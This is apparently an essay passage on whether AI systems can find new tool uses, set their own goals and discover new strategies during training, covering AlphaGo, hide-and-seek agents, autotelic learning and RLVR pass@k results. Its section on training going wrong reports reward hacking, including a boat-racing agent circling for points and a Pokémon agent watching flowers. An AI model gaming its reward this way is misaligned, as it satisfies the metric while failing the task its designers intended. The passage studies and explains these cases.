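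Kauffman and Roli argue that no system that obeys classical physics could find new affordances either, because such a system is always in one definite state, while an affordance is only a possibility. They infer that the mind must be partly quantum. But a system can represent a possibility without being in an indefinite state itself. For example, a weather program can forecast a 60% chance of rain while every part of the computer is in a definite state.

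Their evidence for the quantum mind includes reports of telepathy and precognition, of random number generators that behave less randomly around massive public events, and of people who influence a physics experiment by trying to. They say these data should be taken seriously and either extended or disconfirmed. Most scientists do not accept that telepathy or precognition happens. Even if the brain did depend on quantum effects, that would not show that it can do something no algorithm can, because an ordinary computer can calculate anything a quantum computer can, given enough time and memory. The brain would have to use some further process that no computer can simulate.

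Jaeger and colleagues offer a better defence, which does not depend on quantum effects. They accept that computers can simulate physical and cognitive processes approximately, but deny that those processes are computations. When Church and Turing developed the theory of computation in the 1930s, a "computer" was a person doing calculations by rote. Their theory described that one human activity, and it is a mistake to treat it as a theory of the brain or the universe. Jaeger and colleagues add that, unlike computations, most physical processes do not obviously consist of separate steps and are rarely deterministic in the same way.

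Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026), in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, support part of this. Their example is the Watt governor, a device with spinning weights that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. We can describe its behavior with a calculation, but the governor does not calculate anything. They think that life and cognition may go beyond what algorithms can describe, but they warn against assuming so. Mathematicians have proved that some questions about models of physical systems are undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case. Those proofs all rely on some kind of infinity, such as unlimited precision, and nobody has shown that nature contains any. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands treat radioactive decay as a likely example of something that no program can predict, but a computer connected to a Geiger counter can use that kind of unpredictability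 too.

The difference between simulating a process and carrying it out matters less for finding new paths than it does elsewhere. A simulated governor does not control a real engine unless someone connects the two. But if a program simulates the guest and outputs "line the sieve with kitchen paper", a robot can follow that instruction and make real coffee. Jaeger could call this mimicry, but since the method works, he would be objecting to how the program found it.

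A review of Jaeger and colleagues' *Naturalizing relevance realization*, posted under the same title on a personal blog, objects that the paper considers only classical computation. The review explores whether unconventional computers could solve the problem of relevance. If they could, a computational view of the mind would remain tenable, but the paper's argument about ordinary programs would be unaffected.

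Jaeger and colleagues present their case as an incompleteness argument, comparable to Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. Roli and colleagues make the same comparison and add that one can always extend a formal model to cover a behaviour it missed, though the process never ends. This is probably the most defensible form of the argument. Every algorithm may well miss some use of a screwdriver, but so will every person, and neither fact implies that algorithms find no new uses. Gödel's theorem is comparable to the claim that every program misses something, but not to the very different claim that no program finds anything new.

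Levin objects that people on both sides mistake the limits of their models for the limits of the things they model. Organicists, who emphasise the creativity of living things, would never accept that we could learn everything an animal can do from a list of its molecules, yet they assume that we can learn everything about a machine from its parts. He recommends finding out what a system can do by experiment.

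### Tests of creative tool use

In a discussion reported in *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022), one participant suggested that no experiments were necessary because, if language models learn only how words are distributed in text, we already know that they do not learn affordances. Another participant disagreed. Jones, one of the speakers, said that researchers had to start by documenting how people and AI systems behave differently.

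Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik (2023) reported such a comparison in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They described problems in which the usual tool was missing, such as drawing a circle without a compass. Participants chose between three objects: one associated with the missing tool but unhelpful (a ruler), one that looked unrelated but would work (a teapot with a round bottom), and one that was irrelevant (a stove). In a separate task, the researchers asked which object went best with the usual tool, and the expected answer was the ruler. They tested 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and five language models.

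| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the object that would work |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88% | 85% |
| Adults | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model | 60% | 9% |

Guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The older model did much worse than that, which suggests that it chose the ruler because "ruler" and "compass" often appear together in text. A system that knew only about words would behave this way. GPT-4, however, usually chose the teapot, though it did worse than the children. The results date from early 2023, and even then the gap between the two OpenAI models was far larger than the gap between GPT-4 and the children.

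Jaeger could object that the test takes place in a small world. The experimenters had already narrowed everything in the house down to three objects and made sure one of them would work, so the participants did not have to decide where to look.

Later tests left more for the model to do. In *MacGyver*, Yufei Tian and colleagues (2024) collected more than 1,600 everyday problems that call for using objects in unusual ways, and asked people and language models to write solutions. People did well with familiar tasks but struggled where they lacked specialised knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible actions, which is roughly what we would expect from systems that learned about objects only from text.

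In *Creative Robot Tool Use with Large Language Models*, Mengdi Xu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the code that controlled real robots. A four-legged robot crossed from one sofa to another by using a surfboard as a bridge, and a robot arm used a hammer to reach a carton of milk. No programmer had written a routine for bridging gaps with surfboards, but the researchers had given the model a set of basic skills and a description of the objects. The task was therefore closer to the LEGO world than to one in which a robot has to find the surfboard for itself.

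*EscapeBench* (2024), by Cheng Qian and colleagues, tests language models on text versions of escape-room games, where a player must collect objects and use them in unconventional ways without being told what each is for. Without hints, the models of that time got through only about 15% of a game on average. These games are closer to Jaeger's large world, because the player has to work out what is relevant over a long series of steps. They still aren't fully open, since a designer decided in advance which uses would work, and a player who thinks of another good use gets no credit.

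These tests used models from 2023 and 2024. Much more capable models have since replaced them, so the scores do not show how well the best systems of late 2026 would do. The failures don't show that no program could succeed, and a success counts against Roli and colleagues' argument only if the use was new to the system. The training data may, for example, have included an online description of drawing circles round a teapot. The workshop report warned that this problem would affect many measures of AI as developers trained their systems on more and more public data.

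A cleaner test would use an object that did not exist when the model was trained. An experimenter could make a tool with an odd combination of properties, such as a rod that is stiff when cold and springy when warm, and give it to a robot without a description. The robot's task would be one it could accomplish only by noticing and using the springiness. If it succeeded, Roli and colleagues could still say that the use was implicit in its sensors and training. But that reply would be just a matter of definition unless they named a use, before the test, that they expect no robot to find.

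## Goals the designers did not set

An AI system could pass every test of creative tool use and still do only what somebody else wanted. People who read the claim as being about goals would say that such a system lacks something, however inventive its methods were.

Whether machines ever set their own goals depends on the kind of goal. A caterer's final goal for the day may be to feed eighty guests. When her oven fails, she forms a sub-goal, such as borrowing the neighbour's. On a free afternoon, she may also try baking bread with steam to learn how, though nobody has ordered any.

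AI systems already form sub-goals, and Chai and Railton think nothing in the idea of agency requires someone else to set the final goals, since people and other animals revise theirs. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a sub-goal can outlast the situation that produced it. Some octopuses have learned that they benefit from hunting with fish, and they might look for fish the next time they hunt. In the paper's view, developing new goals in this way is what makes something an agent, so these octopuses are agents even though they never chose to want food.

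According to the biological argument, organisms have final goals of their own because they make and maintain themselves, while programs do not maintain themselves and can only get their final goals from people.

### Staying alive as a goal

Jaeger bases the argument on autopoiesis, or self-manufacture. A cell's metabolism makes proteins, fats and other large molecules. These fold and assemble into working parts, but only under the right chemical conditions. The cell's membrane maintains those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves, and the membrane is made of parts that the metabolism produced. If any of these processes stops for long, so do the others. A cell therefore has to keep working to exist, and Jaeger concludes that staying alive is a goal nobody gave it.

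A program doesn't have to do anything to keep existing. Someone can store it, erase it from one computer and load it onto another, and it will run as well as before. Jaeger accepts that a program can choose among tasks without human help, but he holds that it always does so on behalf of the people who supplied its instructions, objectives and data.

Soto and Sonnenschein (2025), in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, also conclude that any agency a machine seems to have is "of external origin". They think only cells can have minimal agency, and they exclude viruses, which cannot replicate without a host cell. They also argue that things can go well or badly for an organism, which can fall ill, but not for a rock. They ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded.

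Cells make themselves, but it is harder to explain people's goals this way. The guest in the strange kitchen doesn't need coffee to survive, and some people risk their lives to climb mountains. Jaeger could say that such goals grow out of bodies and minds that evolved to stay alive. That is probably true, but it means that a goal can be a person's own without helping her survive, so we need some other account of what makes it hers.

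Ordinary programs don't maintain themselves, but perhaps people could build some that do. Jaeger accepts that simulations can reproduce the dynamics of self-manufacture, and that simple self-producing patterns have long existed in software. He doubts that even a very good simulation would be alive, because a program does not make the computer it runs on, whereas a cell makes the molecules that read its genes. He thinks a program with goals of its own would have to generate its own hardware, which nobody knows how to make it do.

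*OpenLife* (2026) describes six language-model agents that had something to lose, because they ran for a long time on a limited amount of money. Unprompted messages from the agents came to make up most of the total. But their share rose steeply after the researchers changed how they framed the agents' situation, one of several changes they made during the run, and they say they cannot separate the effect of this change from behaviour that emerged by itself. They later gave the agents a basic income of $15 a day. The experiment would not satisfy Jaeger in any case, because people decided that the agents needed money.

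*Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) criticises the more general claim that agency requires metabolism. It accepts that organisms differ in important ways from existing robots, but argues that the claim relies on inferring what agency could be from the agency we happen to know, without empirical or conceptual support. In 1780, everything that could both propel and steer itself through the air had muscles, but this did not show that such flight requires muscles.

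Jaeger can reply that he explains why metabolism gives rise to goals, rather than just generalising from the agents we know. His explanation may well show one way for a system to have goals of its own, but it doesn't rule out other ways.

Chai and Railton avoid the issue by defining agency in terms of abilities, such as representing one's surroundings, planning and learning from feedback. They are willing to count both a sponge larva looking for a place to settle and a robot vacuum cleaner as very limited agents. This is a reasonable way to classify systems, but it doesn't answer Jaeger's question about who has the goal of a clean floor.

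### Evolution as a source of goals

An organism doesn't choose its basic goals either. A bacterium swims towards sugar because its ancestors that did so left more descendants. Jaeger grants that goal-oriented behaviour often results from natural selection. Sigaud and colleagues describe proposals that evolution produced both bodily drives, such as hunger, and the curiosity that leads animals to learn things they may need later. If a goal counts as borrowed whenever something outside the individual put it there, an organism's basic goals are borrowed too.

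Evolution doesn't want anything, however, so a bacterium isn't working for anyone, while a driverless taxi works for its owner and passengers. The bacterium also usually benefits from reaching the sugar. Soto and Sonnenschein would object to the whole comparison. They quote the philosopher Lenny Moss, who complained that modern biology had moved the power to adapt out of the organism and into an external force, which Daniel Dennett called an algorithm.

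Suppose a laboratory builds an exact copy of a natural bacterium from simple chemicals, because a company wants it to eat spilled oil. The copy makes and maintains itself just as the natural one does. Either its goals are its own, in which case a system can have its own goals even if its designers built it for a purpose, or its goals are borrowed from its designers, in which case self-maintenance isn't enough to give a system its own goals.

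Jaeger expects that artificial general intelligence, if it ever comes, will come from a biological laboratory, so he should probably say that its goals would be its own. But then a program's goals are not necessarily borrowed just because people designed it and had a use for it, and the argument has to rest entirely on self-maintenance. Soto and Sonnenschein could deny that the laboratory-made system's goals are its own, because they also require an organism to descend from earlier organisms.

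Evolution does not set goals in quite the way a client or an engineer does, because there is nobody behind it for the organism to serve. But the bacterium, like the taxi, did not choose its goal.

### Does it matter where a goal comes from?

A program might still find new ways to reach its goals even if all of those goals are borrowed. In 1714, the British Parliament offered a prize for a practical way to find a ship's longitude. John Harrison, a carpenter by training, built a clock that kept accurate time at sea, though many people had expected the answer to come from astronomy. Parliament set the goal and an appointed board judged whether he had reached it, but neither told him how. Soto and Sonnenschein ask who evaluates success, and in the case of new paths, it can be someone other than whoever finds them.

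The source of a goal could still make an indirect difference. People often work harder at things they care about, and Harrison spent decades on his clocks. Someone who understands why a goal matters may also notice when it is the wrong goal, as when a caterer realises that the client has given her the wrong date. But a program can persist for as long as its harness keeps it running, and people can tell it what a task is for. If caring about the outcome helps an agent find new methods in some other way, experiments should show systems with goals set by people repeatedly failing where organisms succeed.

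### Choosing goals by learning progress

Researchers call an AI agent *autotelic* if it can generate, discover or select its own goals. They usually build such agents to learn a wide range of skills without a person planning what to teach them.

The agent needs some way to decide what to practise. If it always picked the goal it was worst at, it could spend forever on something impossible. If it picked whatever was most unfamiliar, random noise might hold its attention. A common solution is to pick goals by *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate. In Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, the learning progress for a goal *g* is

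LP(*g*) = |*C*ₙₒw(*g*) − *C*ₚₐₛₜ(*g*)|

where *C*ₙₒw is the agent's estimated chance of reaching the goal now and *C*ₚₐₛₜ is the estimate from some time earlier. The agent usually picks goals in proportion to their learning progress, but it makes a fraction *ε* of its choices at random so that it keeps checking the others. With *n* goals, the chance of picking *g* is

P(*g*) = *ε* / *n* + (1 − *ε*) × LP(*g*) / (sum of LP over all goals)

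In their system, *ε* starts at 1, when the agent knows nothing about its own progress, and falls to 0.2. Suppose a kitchen robot that has reached this stage has three goals:

| Goal | Past success | Success now | Learning progress | Chance of practising it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill a glass | 96% | 98% | 0.02 | 12% |
| Crack an egg | 30% | 54% | 0.24 | 71% |
| Flip a pancake | 0% | 4% | 0.04 | 17% |

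For the egg, the calculation is 0.2 / 3 + 0.8 × 0.24 / 0.30, or about 0.71. The robot mostly practises cracking eggs, because filling a glass is too easy to teach it much and flipping pancakes is still too hard. Once its success with eggs levels off, its learning progress falls towards zero, and it turns to pancakes if it has begun to improve at them. A decline counts the same as an improvement in the formula, so if the robot later gets worse at cracking eggs, it will practise them again.

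Success rates are hard to estimate in practice. Testing the agent on every goal takes too long when there are many, but updating the estimates only for the goals it practises ignores how practice at one goal can help with others. Gaven and colleagues trained a language model to predict success from a description of the goal, so that an attempt at one goal also updates the estimates for similar ones. In their text-based test world, an agent using this method mastered all the goals. Earlier methods failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups.

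The designers wrote the rule for choosing what to practise, and they supplied the goals and the test for whether the robot had reached each one. So the final goal, to get better at as many things as possible, came from them. But what the robot practises at any given time depends on its own record of success and failure, much as the route in the grid depended on where the wall was. The rule also plays roughly the same role as curiosity in people, who did not choose to be curious.

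The fixed list of goals is a more serious limitation, since a robot with three goals will never add a fourth. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas and Teodorescu, 2023) replaces the list with a language model that generates new goals, breaks them down into sub-goals the agent has already mastered, and supplies the reward for each. The agents learned a wide range of skills in a text-based world without any hand-coded goals or rewards.

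The critic can then say that the goals came from text people wrote, and there is some evidence for this. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let a small language model set its own tasks over many runs. Its tasks included writing a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs for spotting square numbers, all common exercises in its training data. It explored its surroundings only if the prompt encouraged it to. Nachkov and colleagues conclude that "there is no absolute open-endedness", because an agent's prompt or the way people built it always constrains its goals. That is true of any system, including a person, whose body and upbringing constrain what she wants. The list of beginner's exercises is better evidence that this particular model was poor at coming up with original tasks.

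### Language models without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) told more capable models that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. He ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final response in one cycle became a private note to itself in the next. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly, but it could not run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

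Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns:

- In seven runs, the agents invented projects and carried them out. One run of OpenAI's o3 took up algorithms that imitate the scent trails of ants, proposed adding a repellent scent to mark bad routes, worked out the mathematics and wrote a simulation. It couldn't run the simulation, but it found four bugs by thinking through what the code would do.
- In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. One run of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by sending a message. It read its notes instead, and then revised the experiment.
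- In seven runs, the agents philosophised about their own nature. One run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 went from the Ship of Theseus to the idea that its existence had meaning because it was finite.

All six runs of the two OpenAI models produced projects, and all three runs of Opus produced philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session.

Szeider warns against treating any of this as evidence of consciousness or genuine self-awareness, and thinks that training on human text is the most plausible explanation. Ten cycles may be too few to show how the behaviour would develop. The consistency within each model fits the view that training largely determined what the agents chose, but the settings also made runs more alike by keeping the models' output close to the most likely text. The prompt also came close to setting a task, because it described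 the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore.

A larger experiment found much less activity. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, gave ten models, mostly small or older ones, folders of realistic records from public services, such as a hospital's staffing plans. The records contained problems that needed attention. In 1,800 runs with open-ended prompts, such as "Do what you want," the agents read the records in 97% of runs but produced a file or chose a task in only 19%. In about a third of these runs, the agent said it needed an instruction. When the prompt asked for a short summary, 86% of runs produced something. The agents could not ask anyone questions, so some of the runs counted as idle might have led to useful work if a person had been there to answer.

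These results show what the models tend to do without instructions, but not what they could do. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so it isn't surprising that many of them wait for one.

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, tested whether goals that agents set for themselves lead to anything useful. They put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island with hills, cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent spent thirty hours there. The island reset every hour, but the agents kept their notes. Nobody gave them an objective. They built towers, tried bowling with the rock, and tested whether a block goes higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which it does. One agent surrounded a monument with eight cubes and set itself the challenge of hopping all the way round without touching the ground.

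Afterwards, the researchers gave the agents four measurable goals, such as building the tallest tower in a fixed time. The experienced agents generally did better than agents that had never been on the island. The improvement came from their notes. Deleting an agent's entries about a technique made it worse at the task that needed that technique, while deleting a false belief it had picked up made it better. Some agents also found an effective technique that the designers did not know the simulator allowed.

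The agents' tendency to explore came partly from the designers. In the 13 main runs, a file described the agent as curious and easily bored. Only five further runs with the same model omitted this description. But the file did not mention bowling or throwing in mid-jump. As with learning progress, people supplied a general disposition, and the specific goals came from the model and what it found on the island.

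### Should there be a fifth condition?

The four conditions for open-ended adaptivity don't specify who set the goal. We could add a fifth, that the goal must not come from the system's makers, but it would test whether a system's goals are original, which is separate from whether its methods are. Harrison's clock would fail this condition. The agent that decided to write a prime-number checker might pass, although it then used a method that thousands of programmers had used before.

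Self-chosen goals can help a system meet the condition that there is no fixed limit to the kinds of path it can find. If a system practises only what its makers think of, their ideas limit what it can learn. A system that chooses what to learn can pick up skills before anyone knows what they are for, as the agents on the island did when they learned to throw blocks higher. A system could also meet the condition without practising in advance, if it worked out each new method when it needed it.

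Sub-goals matter more directly because they are part of the path. When an AI system reaches a goal by an apparently new method, we need to know whether its designers named or rewarded the steps along the way.

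## New strategies found during training

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human Go players. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and DeepMind rewarded it only for winning, without specifying or scoring individual moves.

Training like this repeats a simple cycle that can lead to a strategy nobody wrote. The network gives every legal move some probability, so it occasionally plays a move it would usually avoid. If games with that move end in wins more often than usual, the learning procedure makes the move more likely. In the next games, the network plays slightly better against an opponent that has also improved, and another small change can build on the last. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, describes this as stacking up "micro discoveries" millions of times over. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in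 which AI systems surprised the people who built or studied them.

### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On the 37th move of the second game, which it won, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit (a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone) on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. Silver recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. According to DeepMind, the network that predicted human moves gave about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would play this one.

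AlphaGo could choose such an unlikely move because it also searched ahead during the game. It repeatedly tried out continuations, and in outline it picked the next move *a* to explore by the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) measures how well the move has turned out so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the probability from the network that imitates people, *N* is the number of continuations tried, *n*(*a*) is how many of them began with this move, and *c* is a constant.

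Suppose *c* is 5, the position looks even, and the program has tried 40,000 continuations. If 30,000 of those began with a natural move that has a probability of 50%, that move's second term is 5 × 0.5 × 200 / 30,001, or about 0.02. For an untried move with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the second term is 5 × 0.0001 × 200 / 1, or 0.1. The search therefore tries the untried move, and if it turns out well, its *Q* rises and the search returns to it. Human habits affect which moves the search tries first but don't determine which move it finally chooses.

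It is less clear whether move 37 was new in kind. The shoulder hit is an old kind of move, and AlphaGo played it one line higher than usual. But a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent more territory at the side in exchange for influence over the centre, and players had thought this a bad trade. AlphaGo's move therefore went against a principle of the game as well as a habit.

In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games to imitate. Its search usually found better moves than its network did alone, so the network learned to predict the search's choices, and the improved network made later searches better. It played about 29 million games against itself in 40 days. Silver says that it found all the joseki that people play, which are standard corner sequences that players had refined over thousands of years. Later in training it dropped some of them for sequences of its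 own, which top players now study. It also learned in a different order from people, and was slow to understand ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners meet in their first lessons.

The program cannot have copied the human joseki. They were stages that it passed through.

### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward while no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned one when they could see a hider. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but the researchers gave no reward for doing so. The hiders had some time to prepare before the seekers could move. Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams went through six strategies:

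1. The seekers chase and the hiders run away.
2. The hiders use boxes to close off a shelter.
3. The seekers push a ramp against the shelter and climb in.
4. The hiders put the ramps out of reach or lock them before the seekers can move.
5. The seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the shelter.
6. The hiders lock all the boxes before they build.

Each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. For example, seekers had no use for a ramp until there were walls to climb. The researchers built a small environment, and the opponents kept making it harder for each other.

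After about 380 million games, agents began riding on boxes, which the researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed. An agent could push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground, so if it stood on a box and held on, the box moved too.

The agents' skills were less useful on other tasks. Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks that involved counting, memory or building. On only three of the five tasks, the agents did better than the comparison agents.

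### What researchers did not expect

*AI Finds A Way* collects 26 cases from the work of more than 100 researchers, and 16 of the cases had not been documented before. Dharna and colleagues chose them because they were surprising, so they show that AI systems can find new strategies during training, but not how often this happens.

Several of the strategies were ones that experts knew about and had rejected. Libratus, a program that beat leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000 when there was only $100 in the pot. Strong players had mostly avoided such bets because they associated them with bad players. Libratus had worked out when to make them, and with what mixture of good and bad hands, so that opponents couldn't tell which they were facing. Noam Brown, who helped create Libratus, says that the professionals received a log of all the program's hands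 at the end of each day and still lost.

Diplodocus, a program from Meta, played a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players cannot talk. It often played Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval power. In one game as England, it gave up its entire homeland, which left it unable to build new units, but it later recaptured the homeland and finished in a strong position. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, has adopted some of the program's ideas but not its full German opening, which he finds uncomfortably risky even though he suspects it would improve his average results.

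Other strategies were new to the agent but already known to researchers. M-FOS, a learning method for repeated games, discovered a form of extortion in which a player keeps its gains larger than its opponent's by a fixed factor. Game theorists had described this strategy only about ten years earlier. In Chollet's terms this is system-centric novelty, but unlike the engineer who wrote a routine for snow, the developers of M-FOS did not program the strategy in.

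Cases where training went wrong are better evidence that people didn't supply the strategy. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, OpenAI rewarded an agent for its score, expecting this to make it race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the course, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. In *StarCraft II*, agents rewarded for damaging enemies learned to let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage the shields again. An agent rewarded for seeing new screens in *Pokémon Red* stayed in the first town, where moving water and flowers kept changing the picture.

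The designers plainly had not specified these paths, because they wanted something else. They had specified the rewards, though, and the agents' methods scored well on them. Watching flowers is hardly an inventive method, so a path the designers didn't plan may not be much of a discovery.

### An agent that learns to adapt

Unlike AlphaGo and the hide-and-seek agents, which each practised a single game, Google DeepMind's AdA had to handle many. Its simulated world allows 25 billion task variants, according to *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, and training favoured the ones the agent could learn most from.

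In a typical task, AdA might have to hold a black cube when the room contains none. A hidden rule might turn a yellow ball and a purple pyramid into a black cube when they touch, while another makes a different pair disappear. AdA gets several attempts at the same task and remembers the earlier ones. Its training rewarded success across the attempts, so it could do better by using the first one to find out the rules.

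After training, AdA's developers tested it on tasks it had never seen. It worked out hidden rules and improved its approach within minutes, at about the pace of human players. Its weights stayed fixed, so this learning took place in its memory. At least in this simulated world, then, a trained agent could do more than repeat what it had found in training. However, the new tasks used the same kinds of objects, movements and rules as the old ones, so AdA was adapting to new tasks through a familiar activity, discovering rules of a kind it had practised discovering throughout its training.

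### The sceptical reading

A critic can accept all these results and still deny that they show much adaptivity. People set the rules of every game and supplied the reward. The agents needed millions of trials, while the guest in the kitchen needed one evening. After training, most of the agents could no longer learn because their weights were fixed.

The fixed rules matter because they keep the activity familiar. The supplied reward matters less, since a path can be new even if someone else set the goal. The number of trials shows that the process is inefficient, but taking a long time to find a strategy doesn't make it less new. People took thousands of years to develop the corner openings in Go. The trials raise a different problem, because an agent that has played millions of games has thoroughly rehearsed whatever it does next.

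Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed the effect of fixed weights when they looked for weaknesses in Go programs. They trained a program to beat KataGo, a freely available program that plays better than any human. KataGo's weights stayed fixed while its opponent learned from each game. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It got KataGo to form a loop of stones around a small group, then surrounded the loop and captured it. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late.

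Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. KataGo kept losing the same way because its weights didn't change, whereas a professional would look out for loops in the next game after such a loss.

Its developers and others then tried to fix the weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on positions from the attack, repeated rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of network. Some of these stopped the original attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three, winning up to about 91% of games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a similar search for weaknesses in a leading program for simulated football. The search covered bad decisions with the ball in each of 160 areas of the pitch and found failures, including one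 involving offside.

These defeats suggest that the programs had learned more about what works in the positions their own style of play produces than about why it works. A player who understood that a surrounded group dies if it runs out of free points would apply this to a loop as well, which the programs failed to do. But reinforcement learning produced the attack itself, a new strategy that people hadn't noticed in years of playing against these programs.

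### Does training add anything to a language model?

Language models have learned a huge number of methods from text before reinforcement learning starts. Developers then give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as math questions with known answers. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and call the model before this training the base model.

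The models get much better at giving the right answer on the first try. Either they learn new ways to solve problems during training, or training makes them more likely to use a method they already used occasionally.

To separate these, researchers let both models try each problem many times. A problem counts as solved at *k* attempts, written pass@*k*, if at least one of them is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so

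pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 30% of the time and B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 90% of the time but never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

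The trained model does far better with one attempt, but the base model does better when both have ten. Training made the model's method for A more reliable, but the model lost its method for B.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers estimate pass@*k* from a larger number of attempts, *K*, of which *M* succeeded. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula:

pass@*k* ≈ 1 − C(*K* − *M*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*)

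C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*, and the fraction is the chance that *k* randomly chosen attempts all fail. For example, with 10 attempts and 2 successes, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test with a large model, the base model was about 9% ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the model's single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

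Lucky guesses could have produced some of the base model's successes, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics problems. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

Yue and colleagues also used perplexity to measure how predictable the trained model's solutions were to the base model. A perplexity of 2 means that each word was on average as hard to predict as a coin toss. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the more typical of its own. Yue and colleagues concluded from all these results that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models. However, the perplexity comparison used only two problems. They also found that distillation, which is training on a stronger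 model's written solutions, did extend what a model could solve.

*Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling* (2026) reports the same crossover. A trained model scored higher than its base model with 8 attempts (78.7% to 63.8%) but lower with 128 (88.4% to 91.4%). A model trained with a method modified to encourage more exploration reached 92.9%.

One reason for the lack of new solutions is that the model can learn only from attempts it actually makes. A common method scores each attempt by

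*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *rᵢ* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *r̄* is the average over all the attempts at that problem, *σ* is their standard deviation and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about 2.6 and the failures score about −0.4, so training favours the success. If all eight fail, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the problems that most need a new method therefore provide no signal.

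*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) concludes that ordinary training without outside exploration can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model contains.

### Gains beyond the base model

In some experiments, training has done more than sharpen existing skills. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), researchers trained models on families of problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. They gave partial credit at first, then rewarded only complete success. After a long period of failure, the models suddenly mastered some of these families. They could then solve harder versions and combine what they had learned in new ways, but still failed when a problem called for a different kind of approach. On easier problems, or with a weaker training set-up, training mainly sharpened existing skills.

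Partial credit helps because it distinguishes between failed attempts. But by using it, people also gave the model more guidance than they would have by rewarding only success, so the result is weaker evidence that the model found the whole path on its own.

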